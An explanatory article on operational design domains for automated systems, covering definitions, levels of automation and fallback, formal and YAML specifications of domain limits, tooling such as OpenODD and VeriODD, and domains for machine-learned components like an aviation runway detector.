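# Operational design domains for automated systems: specifying the limits, detecting and warning of an exit, and stopping safely

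## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. The term began with self-driving cars, and people who build trains, ships, aircraft and farm robots now use it too. Every such system has limits. A car that steers itself well on a dry motorway may be unable to do so on a snow-covered village street, so its maker must state the conditions in which it may drive itself, and the car needs a way to detect when it has reached the limits of those conditions.

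Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, for example, does all the driving on certain roads, with a person in the driver's seat who must take over on request. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) lists its conditions as of April 2024. A driver could switch it on only on an Autobahn, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel. The system handed the driving back in heavy rain, heavy fog or a snowstorm, or at a construction site. When the car reaches roadworks, the person has to drive even though nothing in the car has broken, because Mercedes did not design the system for that stretch of road.

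### Definitions and history

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its vocabulary for automated driving, *J3016* (2021), defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent, but the list is not exhaustive. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives itself only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route. Each feature has a single ODD, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only while every variable stays within its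 limits. A feature that needs lane lines is outside its ODD when they are missing, even in perfect weather.

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, repeats this definition almost word for word. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also borrowed the wording, but its guidance on machine learning applies the term to a single component whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data, such as an image detector. EASA uses another term for the conditions for the system around that component. The ODD of a detector that finds runways in camera images may therefore need limits on viewing angle or image contrast, which a description of the flight would not normally include.

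SAE published the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. The ODD entered public policy in September 2016, when the US Department of Transportation (DOT) and its road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a French transport ministry paper, reproduces the American wording: a description of the specific domains in which a system "is designed to properly operate", including road types, speed range, weather and daylight. DOT's shorter account for the public, *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*, describes the ODD as how and where the vehicle is supposed to function. In the 2016 policy, DOT and NHTSA also asked makers to develop tests that establish a safe ODD for each system and to summarize it in plain language in the owner's manual.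 In 2017 NHTSA described the ODD in terms of "where" (road types, speeds) and "when" (day or night, weather limits).

DGITM treats the SAE definition as derived from the DOT one. That may be right, but SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a revision that added supporting terms, and the DOT policy are both dated September 2016, so either definition could have been based on the other.

### Four domains with similar names

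ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard known as ISO 34503, puts three companion terms beside the ODD: the operational domain, the target operational domain and the current operational domain. They are easy to mix up, and a small example helps. Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, describes the world with two attributes, an attribute being one measurable condition. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural. Time of day can be day or night. The operational domain is then every pair that these values can form:

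{motorway, regional, rural} × {day, night}

That gives six pairs. Suppose a maker designs a car to drive itself on motorways in daylight. Its ODD is the part of the operational domain where both (road type = motorway) and (time = day) hold, which leaves only one pair. An airport shuttle company wants to run the car along a motorway day and night. One December afternoon, the sun sets during a trip.

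| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | The whole space of conditions a system could meet | All six pairs |
| Operational design domain | The conditions for which the maker designed the system | (motorway, day) |
| Target operational domain | The conditions to expect where the system is to work | (motorway, day) and (motorway, night) |
| Current operational domain | The conditions around the vehicle at this moment | (motorway, night), after sunset |

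The car is now outside its ODD, though it is still on the road and inside its target operational domain. This is a problem for the shuttle company because the service it wants covers conditions the maker did not design for. The number of possible combinations grows very fast as attributes are added (ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million), so makers state an ODD as rules rather than as a list. ISO 34503 supplies attributes for these rules, and the OpenODD project is developing a format for writing them.

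Even specialists confuse these terms. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated mobility, lists current and target operational domain as "known synonyms" of the ODD. This contradicts another entry in the same vocabulary, FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), which allows a target domain to contain conditions outside the ODD. ISO is also inconsistent about which is larger. It writes at one point that the target domain will often contain the ODD, at another that one can generally expect the ODD to contain the target domain, and finally that either is possible. The most likely explanation is that ISO is mixing what buyers want with what happens in practice. A city that buys a driverless bus service wants an ODD that covers everything on the route, but ISO concedes that in practice no written ODD covers everything that can occur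 on a street. Where the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

Shakeri points to two further sources of confusion. Some people build the operational domain by combining all the current operational domains that vehicles have recorded, which leaves out conditions no vehicle has encountered yet. The term "ODD monitoring" is also unclear about what is being monitored. The ODD is a specification and does not change during operation. The sensors measure the current operational domain, and the monitor compares that measurement with the ODD.

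### The ODD as a design choice

Under SAE International's scheme, the manufacturer sets the ODD. The limits usually follow from what the technology can do, though an SAE footnote adds that they may also reflect business considerations, such as expected revenue and risk management. The ODD therefore does not establish what the system can do, which only testing can show. The car limited to daytime motorway driving might also drive well at night, and its maker may have excluded night driving because the testing would have cost too much. The car might also have a fault that appears in low winter sun at noon, well inside its ODD.

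The literature does not always make this distinction. ISO defines the domain as the conditions in which the system "is designed to operate", but its introduction describes them as the conditions in which the system "can perform" the driving task safely. DGITM examined the consequences of defining the domain by ability. The description then depends on what each maker's sensors can recognise, which makes it hard to agree on a common list of attributes. It also reveals detection abilities that makers probably guard more closely than anything else.

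DGITM also argues that an ODD should not list sudden hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. If it listed the hazards that a system can manage, a person in the car would have to expect the system to hand back control whenever an unlisted hazard appeared, and nobody can learn such a list for every car they drive. The argument works well for any system that relies on a human driver, but DGITM admits that hazards can't be fully separated from surroundings, because fog and dense traffic count as surroundings and both change which hazards a system can detect in time.

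Legal permission to operate is also a separate matter. French law distinguishes the domain for which a maker designed a transport system from its "field of use", the particular routes or areas where it runs. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, lets the manufacturer define the operating conditions only within boundaries set by the regulation. In its first version, those boundaries included a top speed of 60 km/h, so a system that could handle 80 km/h would still have had to be limited to 60. The law may also allow automated driving on a road that is far beyond what a given car can handle.

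### The driving task, levels 3 and 4, and fallback

SAE International defines the driving task as everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis.

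SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, according to what the human and the system each do. At levels 3 and 4, the ADS does all the driving inside its ODD. At level 3, a human stays ready to take over when the ADS issues a request, while a level 4 ADS can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the newest edition of J3016, describes level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", but warns that such short descriptions are not the definitions. The warning is sensible because, as Kim (2026) notes, SAE wrote the taxonomy for experts, but journalists and the public also use it.

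A system's automation level indicates little about its capability unless its ODD is also known. Airport people movers have run at level 4 for decades, but on fixed courses behind barriers that keep everything else out. A level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a much harder task despite its lower level.

Fallback is what the system or a human does when the system can no longer continue its task, because something has failed or because the vehicle is leaving its ODD. A person may simply take the wheel and drive on. If the trip cannot or should not continue, the aim is a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is what the ADS does to reach that state.

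A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society called the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous. SAE's definition can cover both a car stopped in its own lane and one that has driven itself back to the depot. Stopping in lane may be dangerous on a motorway, and the NHTSA policy preferred a stop outside the active lanes where one is available. UN rules adopted in 2026 use "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term that is probably more accurate.

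### Who has to act at an ODD exit

An ODD exit is the moment at least one condition of the ODD stops being met. In one SAE International example, a level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It continues with the help of a digital map and the vehicle ahead until the lines return. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the feature prompts the human to take over. SAE does not necessarily count the first gap as an exit, because it leaves the ADS to determine when a change in conditions requires fallback. This suits engineers, but an outsider cannot tell from the words "clearly visible lane lines" alone whether a car was inside its ODD.

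At levels 1 and 2, the system only supports the driver, who supervises throughout and must take over at once when necessary. From level 3 upwards, the system must do the monitoring. A level 3 ADS determines whether it is about to exceed its limits and, if so, issues a "request to intervene" (SAE's term), also known as a transition demand. It keeps driving for at least several seconds, and then the human takes over and decides whether to continue or stop.

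Some vehicles have a separate function that brings them to a controlled stop in their path if the human does not respond. Some level 3 systems can also reach a minimal risk condition on their own in easy cases, such as when there is a clear shoulder alongside. Neither ability makes a system level 4, because a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed.

At level 4 the duty therefore lies with the ADS. As a motorway feature nears the last junction of its ODD, it may alert the person in the driver's seat, who will probably want to drive the rest of the way home. But that person counts as a passenger and may be asleep, and if nobody takes over, the ADS performs the fallback and stops the car. SAE lets a system operate outside its ODD for a time while it does this, since otherwise a car overtaken by thick fog could not pull over. Safety may therefore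 depend on a manoeuvre performed in conditions that the system's ordinary driving was not designed for. Level 5 has no ODD limits, but even a level 5 vehicle would have to stop and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road.

SAE assigns these roles by design, whatever people do in practice. Level 3 assumes a person who can respond to a request to intervene, but in 2016 NHTSA told manufacturers to plan fallback for drivers who may be inattentive, drowsy, drunk or otherwise impaired. On that view, a level 3 car also needs a way to handle a driver who doesn't respond.

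### Trains, ships and aircraft

The ODD works in much the same way outside road traffic, but stopping works differently. A driverless metro runs in a domain that its builders can largely construct, with fenced track and platform-edge doors. Stopping on the line is normally safe because the signalling keeps other trains away, although a train on fire should get out of the tunnel first. A ship's domain may include sea state, visibility and traffic density. A large ship takes a long distance to stop, and wind and current can then carry it onto rocks, so its safe state may be holding position under power or lying at anchor. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so when an automatic function leaves its domain, the pilot or another system must keep flying the aeroplane until it can land. If a runway detector can no longer be relied on during an approach, the closest equivalent to stopping may be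 to withdraw its output, after which the pilots continue by other means or climb away and try again.

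## Writing the domain as checkable conditions

A program cannot evaluate a phrase such as "clearly visible lane lines". An ODD is checkable when everyone with the same measurements reaches the same answer about whether a situation is inside it. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers, made this a requirement in its 2021 concept paper for OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs. Every situation must count as either inside or outside. Fog thickens gradually, but whoever writes the ODD still has to pick the point where the answer changes.

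The author first chooses the attributes, then gives each one a unit and a range. The author next states which combinations of values the system may operate in, and finally sets a rule for every condition that the text leaves out.

For example, an invented car is allowed to drive itself on mapped, divided motorways at up to 130 km/h, as long as rain stays below 10 mm/h and visibility is at least 200 m. When rain exceeds 4 mm/h, its maximum speed drops to 80 km/h. "Mapped" means the car carries a detailed map of the road, and "divided" means a barrier or a strip of land separates the two directions of traffic.

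### Choosing the attributes

A maker can start from the hierarchy of attributes in ISO 34503, which has three main branches. The motorway car uses attributes from each.

| Branch | What it contains | Used by the motorway car |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones; drivable area (type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface); junctions; basic, special and temporary structures | Road type, divided or not, mapped or not |
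| Environmental conditions | Weather (air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall); particulates; illumination; connectivity | Rain rate, visibility |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users; the vehicle itself | The car's own speed |

ISO classifies anything that cannot move from its place as scenery, including things that change state, such as traffic lights and movable bridges. It rather oddly groups connectivity, such as a mobile data link, with the weather.

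A maker can define the domain at any level of the hierarchy, but one who picks a high-level attribute must comply with everything beneath it, mentioned or not. Khastgir (2020) set this requirement in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, the first edition of PAS 1883, a British specification that later contributed to the ISO standard. The taxonomy divides motorways into those with and without active traffic management, so a maker who writes only "motorway" has promised that the car can handle both.

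The maker cannot tell from a taxonomy alone which attributes matter for a particular car, but can find out by working backwards from accidents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a method that picks attributes by analysing hazards and tracing their causes through fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. For the motorway car, one hazard is that it cannot stop within the distance it can see. Tracing that back leads to speed, visibility and the grip of the road surface. Grip is missing from the car's list, even though it affects stopping distance.

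ISO 34503 also sets requirements for the definition format, or how the conditions are written. These cover the definition mode, human readability, inclusions, exclusions, conditional statements, relationships between attributes, objective boundaries, and how statements combine. ASAM describes the format as a high-level one for regulators and people who do not write code.

Because the ISO standard replaced much of PAS 1883, the British Standards Institution (BSI) turned the British document into a guide to the international one. BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (March 2025) explains the grammar of ODD statements at more length, gives more examples, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as cyclists. In the scope it put out for consultation (*PAS 1883 Operational design domain*), BSI promised detailed examples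 of how to describe wind and rain across space and time, and listed the format of an ODD as both covered and excluded.

A more serious gap is that the ISO standard excludes monitoring requirements and basic test procedures for ODD attributes. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard and still write a condition that the car cannot observe. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 had the same exclusion, but it required the ADS to monitor ODD attributes and, in trials, let a safety operator or dispatcher do so instead. BSI says the 2025 guide "supports monitoring", though the consultation scope still excluded monitoring requirements.

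### Units, ranges and the place of measurement

Each attribute needs a type. Road type is a choice from a list, "divided" is true or false, and rain rate is a number. ASAM's concept paper requires a unit for every number except a pure ratio. It also separates the attribute "rain", which is either present or absent, from the parameters that measure it, such as rainfall rate and droplet size.

A maker that specifies a rainfall rate such as 4 mm/h also has to state a period and a place, for instance the average over the past minute at the car's position. A thirty-second cloudburst can exceed 4 mm/h many times over and barely change the hourly average, and rain may be falling a kilometre ahead but not at the car. This is presumably why BSI wanted examples of rain across space and time.

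The place of measurement matters even more for objects. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives every attribute a value at a particular time and location, and defines the current operational domain as the values at the vehicle's own coordinates. This works for road type but not for an attribute such as "pedestrian present". A person standing 50 m ahead is not at the car's coordinates, so under a literal reading the attribute would become true only when the car reached that person. A usable definition has to specify a stretch of road, such as the carriageway for the next 300 m. Shakeri acknowledges that measurement questions remain open, including whether to treat an object as a point or give it a radius.

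A condition should also make clear whether a range includes its endpoints. Shakeri's worked example limits a car to motorways "up to" 60 km/h, but its formula requires a speed below 60. A car travelling at exactly 60 km/h therefore meets the written condition but violates the formula. The difference poses no safety risk, but a test at that speed will give the wrong result, and test engineers tend to choose boundary values.

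### The domain as a set

Shakeri's formalisation makes precise what a written ODD is. It starts with attributes A₁ to Aₙ and a data type for each, D₁ to Dₙ, which is the set of values that the attribute can take. As in the earlier example with six pairs, the operational domain (OD) is the product of these sets:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A statement compares one attribute with one value, using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥, and it is either true or false at a given time and place. The author builds a specification, Spec, out of statements by means of "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). Spec is then a predicate, a test that each point of the space either passes or fails, and the ODD is the set of points that pass:

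ODD = {x ∈ OD | Spec(x) is true}

If an attribute is a real number, such as speed, this set is infinite, but the specification stays short. Monitoring is also simple to define, because the current operational domain is inside the ODD exactly when it satisfies Spec.

Shakeri leaves conditional and time-dependent statements to future work. The grammar can already express conditionals, because "if P, then Q" means "not both P and not Q", or ¬(P ∧ ¬Q), which needs only the two available operators, negation and conjunction. It cannot express a time-dependent rule such as "visibility has been below 200 m for more than five seconds", because the rule depends on many moments and each statement in the formalisation describes only one.

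### The motorway car as a formula

The car has six attributes:

| Symbol | Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| r | Road type | motorway, regional, rural |
| d | Divided carriageway | true, false |
| m | Mapped road | true, false |
| v | Speed of the car | 0 or more, in km/h |
| p | Rain rate | 0 or more, in mm/h |
| s | Visibility | 0 or more, in m |

Its operational domain is the product of these six sets, and its ODD consists of the points for which the following is true:

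(r = motorway) ∧ d ∧ m ∧ (v ≤ 130) ∧ (p < 10) ∧ (s ≥ 200) ∧ ¬(p > 4 ∧ v > 80)

The last part is the conditional rule about rain, which excludes speeds above 80 km/h when rainfall exceeds 4 mm/h.

The same content fits into a short file. Such files are often written in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values. The layout here follows a parking example in *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) and adds a line for unlisted conditions.

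```yaml
unlisted_conditions: forbidden

basic_limits:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: motorway
    divided: true
    mapped: true
    speed: "<= 130 km/h"
    rain_rate: "< 10 mm/h"
    visibility: ">= 200 m"

too_fast_for_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rain_rate: "> 4 mm/h"
    speed: "> 80 km/h"

motorway_car:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - basic_limits
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - too_fast_for_rain
```

The module at the bottom is the ODD. It includes everything that meets the basic limits, except when the car is going too fast for the rain.

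Now consider three situations, all on a mapped, divided motorway with nothing else unusual about it.

| Situation | Speed | Rain | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 120 km/h | 2 mm/h | 500 m | Inside |
| Steady rain | 100 km/h | 6 mm/h | 400 m | Outside: too fast for the rain |
| Fog | 70 km/h | 0 mm/h | 150 m | Outside: visibility too low |

In steady rain, every value is within its range (100 is below 130, 6 is below 10 and 400 is above 200), but the combination fails. The car can correct this itself by slowing to 80 km/h, which brings it back inside the domain. In the fog, changing speed won't help because the car can't control visibility, so it has to hand over or stop.

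Under the rain rule, a car doing 130 km/h is inside its ODD at 4.0 mm/h of rain, but at 4.1 it is outside until it slows by 50 km/h. This takes about 14 seconds at a gentle deceleration of 1 m/s². The maker can have the car slow down before the rain reaches 4 mm/h, or allow a grace period in the specification, though Shakeri's grammar lacks timed statements of this kind.

### Checking by machine

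A person can check six attributes by hand, but real specifications are much larger. Rafie and colleagues built VeriODD, a tool that translates a YAML file directly into SMT-LIB, an input language for solvers such as Z3. A solver searches for values that make a formula true and, if it finds any, reports the formula as satisfiable. VeriODD can also write the file out as a logical formula for people to review.

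The tool uses a solver to run two checks. One determines whether any situation could satisfy the ODD. If the motorway car's file required rain to be both below 10 mm/h and above 12 mm/h, no situation could, and the author would learn of the contradiction before anyone built anything. The other check determines whether a particular situation is compatible with the ODD.

In the parking example, the system needs a space longer than 12 m on a curve. The file excludes spaces that both have a puddle or snow on them and are on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Rafie and colleagues tested a snow-covered 13 m space on the shoulder of a curve, and the solver correctly rejected it. But the exclusion requires both conditions, so a snowy space elsewhere would pass. The manufacturer may have wanted that, but if someone wrote "and" where they meant "or", a solver would not detect the mistake,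 because the file is consistent either way.

Missing measurements can also make this kind of check misleading. If the fog situation reaches the solver without its visibility figure, the solver can fill in a value that satisfies the ODD, such as 500 m, and report that the situation is compatible with the ODD. A careful user would also check whether the situation is compatible with being *outside* the ODD. If both checks come back satisfiable, the available measurements don't determine whether the situation is inside the ODD.

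Rafie and colleagues compared the output of their translators with the expected text in 145 tests. They also checked up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the time this took grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results show that translation and checking are practical at that size, but they don't show whether the limits in a file are right.

### OpenODD

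An ODD file is of limited use if only its author's software can read it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing taxonomies for relying on natural language and offering no standard way to exchange an ODD between tools. ASAM developed OpenODD to address these problems and released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025).

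The core of OpenODD is a data model that defines the parts of an ODD and how they fit together without prescribing a file format. An author takes attributes from a taxonomy and writes modular rules that include or exclude conditions. The model also covers the operational domain, the target operational domain and the current operational domain, so the same terms can describe a maker's, a city's or a vehicle's conditions. ASAM specifies how to write an ODD as YAML, as a table in a spreadsheet or CSV file, or in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing driving tests. Users can convert an ODD between these formats, so a regulator might read the spreadsheet while a simulator loads the YAML. Toolmakers have begun to use OpenODD, and Cognisarc's *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation* describes an editor for building taxonomies and rules and exporting them as YAML.

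Two domains written in a common format can be compared automatically. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, the conditions expected in a city include fog, snow, dense traffic and cyclists, and an automated vehicle's ODD includes none of these. The comparison lists all four as gaps, and the vehicle may not drive itself there. The city also has traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, while the vehicle reaches only 50 km/h. ASAM does not count this as a gap, because the speed a vehicle can drive and the speed of traffic it can cope with are separate attributes, which the single label "speed" would not distinguish.

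Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple that rejects invalid values. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 m, so a slip such as 28 m produces an error. Because the direction of travel has no default, the person writing the specification must choose left or right.

### How specifications fail

Terms like "heavy rain" can cause problems because people may define them differently. Mercedes-Benz used the phrase in its list of conditions for DRIVE PILOT. ASAM's concept paper gives two incompatible definitions. A table puts heavy rain above 7.6 mm/h, while a code example defines it as more than 5 mm/h with drops over 1 mm across. Rain of 6 mm/h with 2 mm drops is therefore moderate according to the table but heavy according to the code. If a supplier tests a camera against one definition and the carmaker writes the ODD with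 the other, both may wrongly assume that this rain has been covered.

Using numbers does not prevent mistakes, either. The same paper defines "too cold" as an air temperature below 20 °C. One version of the code uses 20 and the other uses −20, which was probably the intended value. Both versions are precise and machine-readable, but a car that followed the 20 °C version would not drive on most days of a European spring.

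An attribute may also be well defined but have no sensor that can measure it. Shakeri mentions smoke, which a vehicle may have no way to detect. Droplet size, in ASAM's definition of heavy rain, is probably another example. The maker could replace the attribute with something the car can measure, such as visibility in place of smoke, or get the value from a weather service or the road operator. Sensors are also never exact. If the motorway car's rain sensor can read 0.5 mm/h too low, a reading of 3.8 is compatible with a true rate of 4.3, at which the car should be doing no more than 80 km/h. The limit in the software therefore has to be stricter than the one in the specification. Choosing and combining sensors is a matter for run-time detection, but whoever writes an ODD should at least know that a sensor exists.

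Separate ranges fail in a different way, because danger often comes from a combination. The distance a car needs to stop is

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Assume a delay of one second. On a damp road that allows 4 m/s², a car doing 130 km/h needs about 199 m, which just fits within the 200 m that the motorway car must be able to see. With more water on the road and only 3 m/s², it needs about 253 m and would hit an obstacle that it first saw at 200. At 80 km/h it needs only 105 m. This is the case for the rain rule, and no set of separate ranges could replace it except by banning either the rain or the speed altogether. Khastgir gives a similar example, with a limit of 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain.

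The rule still fails just after a downpour, when the rain rate falls to zero and the formula permits 130 km/h again although there is still water on the road. The car is then inside its ODD but may need 253 m to stop with only 200 m in view. Rain rate is a poor proxy for grip once the rain has stopped. The maker could fix this by adding the state of the road surface, which is in the ISO hierarchy, provided the car can measure it.

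Merging two ODDs can also permit combinations that neither allowed. ASAM gives the example of a highway ODD for speeds up to 130 km/h in sunshine and an urban ODD for speeds up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. Merging them attribute by attribute would allow both road types, both kinds of weather and speeds up to 130 km/h, and so permit 130 km/h in town in the rain. The merged ODD has to specify the top speed and permitted weather separately for each road type.

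### Conditions that nobody listed

Suppose light snow is falling on the motorway and visibility is 300 m. The motorway car's formula does not mention snow. The rain rate is zero and the other conditions hold, so the formula is true at 130 km/h on a snow-covered road.

On its own, a formula restricts only what it mentions. Shakeri calls this the "permissive assumption", under which the system accepts any value of an attribute that the specification doesn't mention. Under the opposite, restrictive approach, anything unlisted is outside the ODD. An empty specification therefore allows everything in a permissive ODD and nothing in a restrictive one.

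A permissive ODD can be brief because a taxonomy may have hundreds of entries, and a vehicle that can handle nearly all of them needs only a short list of exceptions. But an author can make an exception only for something that has a name. In an example from ASAM, a taxonomy contains low, medium and heavy rainfall and thunderstorms, and someone later adds "cloud burst". A restrictive ODD written before the change still excludes cloudbursts, but a permissive one now includes them, although nobody has designed or tested the vehicle for them.

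The restrictive approach also fits SAE's definition better, as a British project quoted by ASAM points out. A system is unlikely to have been "specifically designed to function" in conditions its designers never thought of. ASAM suggests restrictive mode for the ODD as a whole, with explicit inclusions and exclusions inside it. For safety, this seems clearly the better choice. If an author forgets to list a harmless condition in a restrictive ODD, the car will stop too often and customers will soon complain, whereas failure to exclude a dangerous condition from a permissive ODD may go unnoticed until there is a crash.

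Forbidding everything unlisted takes more thought than it might seem to, though. Snow, tunnels and roadworks can be absent, so forbidding them makes sense. Air temperature cannot be absent. If the motorway car's file has no temperature range and the rule is applied literally, the car may never drive. One of ASAM's proposed syntaxes deals with this by holding every unlisted attribute to a default value, which amounts to adding a further condition to the formula for each of them:

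(Aᵢ = defaultᵢ) for every unlisted attribute Aᵢ

The default for snow would be "none". The default for temperature would have to be a range, so whoever maintains the taxonomy would be setting part of the car's ODD. Skoglund and colleagues also include default values in their templates, and they advise ODD writers to set any safety-critical parameter explicitly. ASAM also recommends stating numerical attributes such as lane width in either mode. A permissive ODD that omits lane width would include lanes 1.5 m wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

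A maker can also mix the two approaches. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenODD lets either mode apply to the whole ODD or to individual attributes. A maker could, for example, forbid unlisted conditions in general but allow them for rainfall. This saves some writing, but it brings back the cloudburst problem on a smaller scale, because the maker accepts any condition that someone later classes as rainfall.

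For the motorway car, "forbidden" is the sensible setting, with explicit ranges for temperature and light and a list of the traffic it can handle. The setting only defines what counts as an exit, so if the car has no check for snow, it will drive into snow at 130 km/h under either rule.

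## Setting the domain of a learned component

The motorway car's formula applies to the whole car. If the car finds lane lines with a neural network trained on thousands of example images, that detector needs its own limits. Rain of 3 mm/h is within the car's domain, but that number isn't enough to tell whether drops on the lens will blur the image too much for the detector to work.

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on this problem and the best worked example, a detector that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) states the detector's domain and checks its training images against that domain.

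### Can anyone specify a learned task?

Engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't specify the task. For example, nobody has a rule that picks out every array of pixels showing a runway, and anyone who had one could program it directly. An ODD is a specification, so it is difficult to write one for a learned component. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases people use learned models because there is no operational domain that they could specify well.

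Even conditions that can be put into words may be hard to check. The runway detector's domain, for example, requires the runway to be fully visible in the picture. To check this from the picture alone, a program has to find the runway, which is the task that engineers could not specify. The conditions people can name, such as fog and dusk, may also not be the ones that matter to a neural network. The network may misread a clear picture because of an unnamed pattern of shadows, and an attacker can cause an error by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Any description in ordinary terms would put both pictures inside the domain. A written ODD for a learned component therefore looks either too vague to check or too coarse to be useful.

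One reply is that it is easier to specify when to use a component than how it should do its task. A hospital can restrict an X-ray program to chest images of adults from one type of scanner without being able to define what a tumour looks like. Similarly, instruments can measure an aircraft's position, speed and surrounding weather without analysing any image.

Others try to specify the data itself. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Pai, Escorihuela and colleagues (2023) contrast this approach with that of self-driving car developers, who usually build an ODD from driving scenarios. They propose dimensions for stating a domain's parameters and sort the data that a learned component can receive into categories. Cappi and colleagues, whose landing system Dario and colleagues adopt, connect the two levels by converting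 the aircraft's position and angles into the geometry of the image and listing the visual features that people use to recognise a runway.

These replies work for deciding where a detector may be used, but not for predicting which images it will get right. Dario and colleagues concede that system-level limits do not always match limits in the data. The objection therefore succeeds against treating an ODD as a guarantee of correct output, but it is much weaker against an ODD that only limits use.

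### What the aviation regulator asks for

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It requires a description of the operating conditions for the whole system, which EASA calls the "operational domain", and an ODD for the learned component that refines this description. ISO uses "operational domain" for every condition that a system could meet, so "the system's domain" is clearer here.

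A learned component needs its own domain description because the system-level one is too coarse to guide the collection of training data. Its engineers may have to add sensor parameters, such as the brightness of a camera image or blur from vibration. EASA asks them to trace each parameter to its counterpart in the system's domain, where one exists.

A component's range can be narrower than the system's. If a detector performs poorly in haze, its engineers can set a stricter visibility limit for it than the aircraft has. When visibility is between the two limits, the aircraft can still fly, but the pilot or another part of the system has to do the detector's work. In exceptional cases, a component's range can be wider than the system's, because training slightly past a limit may improve performance near it. Ranges may also depend on one another, as in the motorway car's rain rule.

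EASA expects engineers to revise the ODD repeatedly during development, and they may stop once the model meets its performance requirements. This is realistic, but it would let a team remove every condition in which the detector does badly until the model passes. Tracing the ODD back to the system's domain is a good safeguard, since it reveals each removed condition as a gap that something else must cover. Experts on both the component and the surrounding system must also review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

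Engineers must also record where the data came from, how accurate it is and how people labelled it, and keep the training, validation and test sets sufficiently independent. The test data must cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Nobody has settled how to demonstrate that level, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

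None of this is binding yet. The 2024 paper describes its methods of compliance as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA (2026) then opened a third issue for comment until 12 August 2026, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed the third issue as "proposed". EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act.

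Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, turned the guidance into a series of steps and applied them to a collision-avoidance system. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, although detail alone doesn't make the limits correct.

### The runway detector's domain

The ODD of the runway detector has four conditions:

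1. The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline and the "piano key" stripes at its start.
2. The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
3. The runway is fully visible in the image, with nothing hiding any part of it.
4. It is clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

The landing cone consists of ranges for six parameters. The first three describe the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and the other three describe its attitude, or how it is tilted and pointed.

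| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
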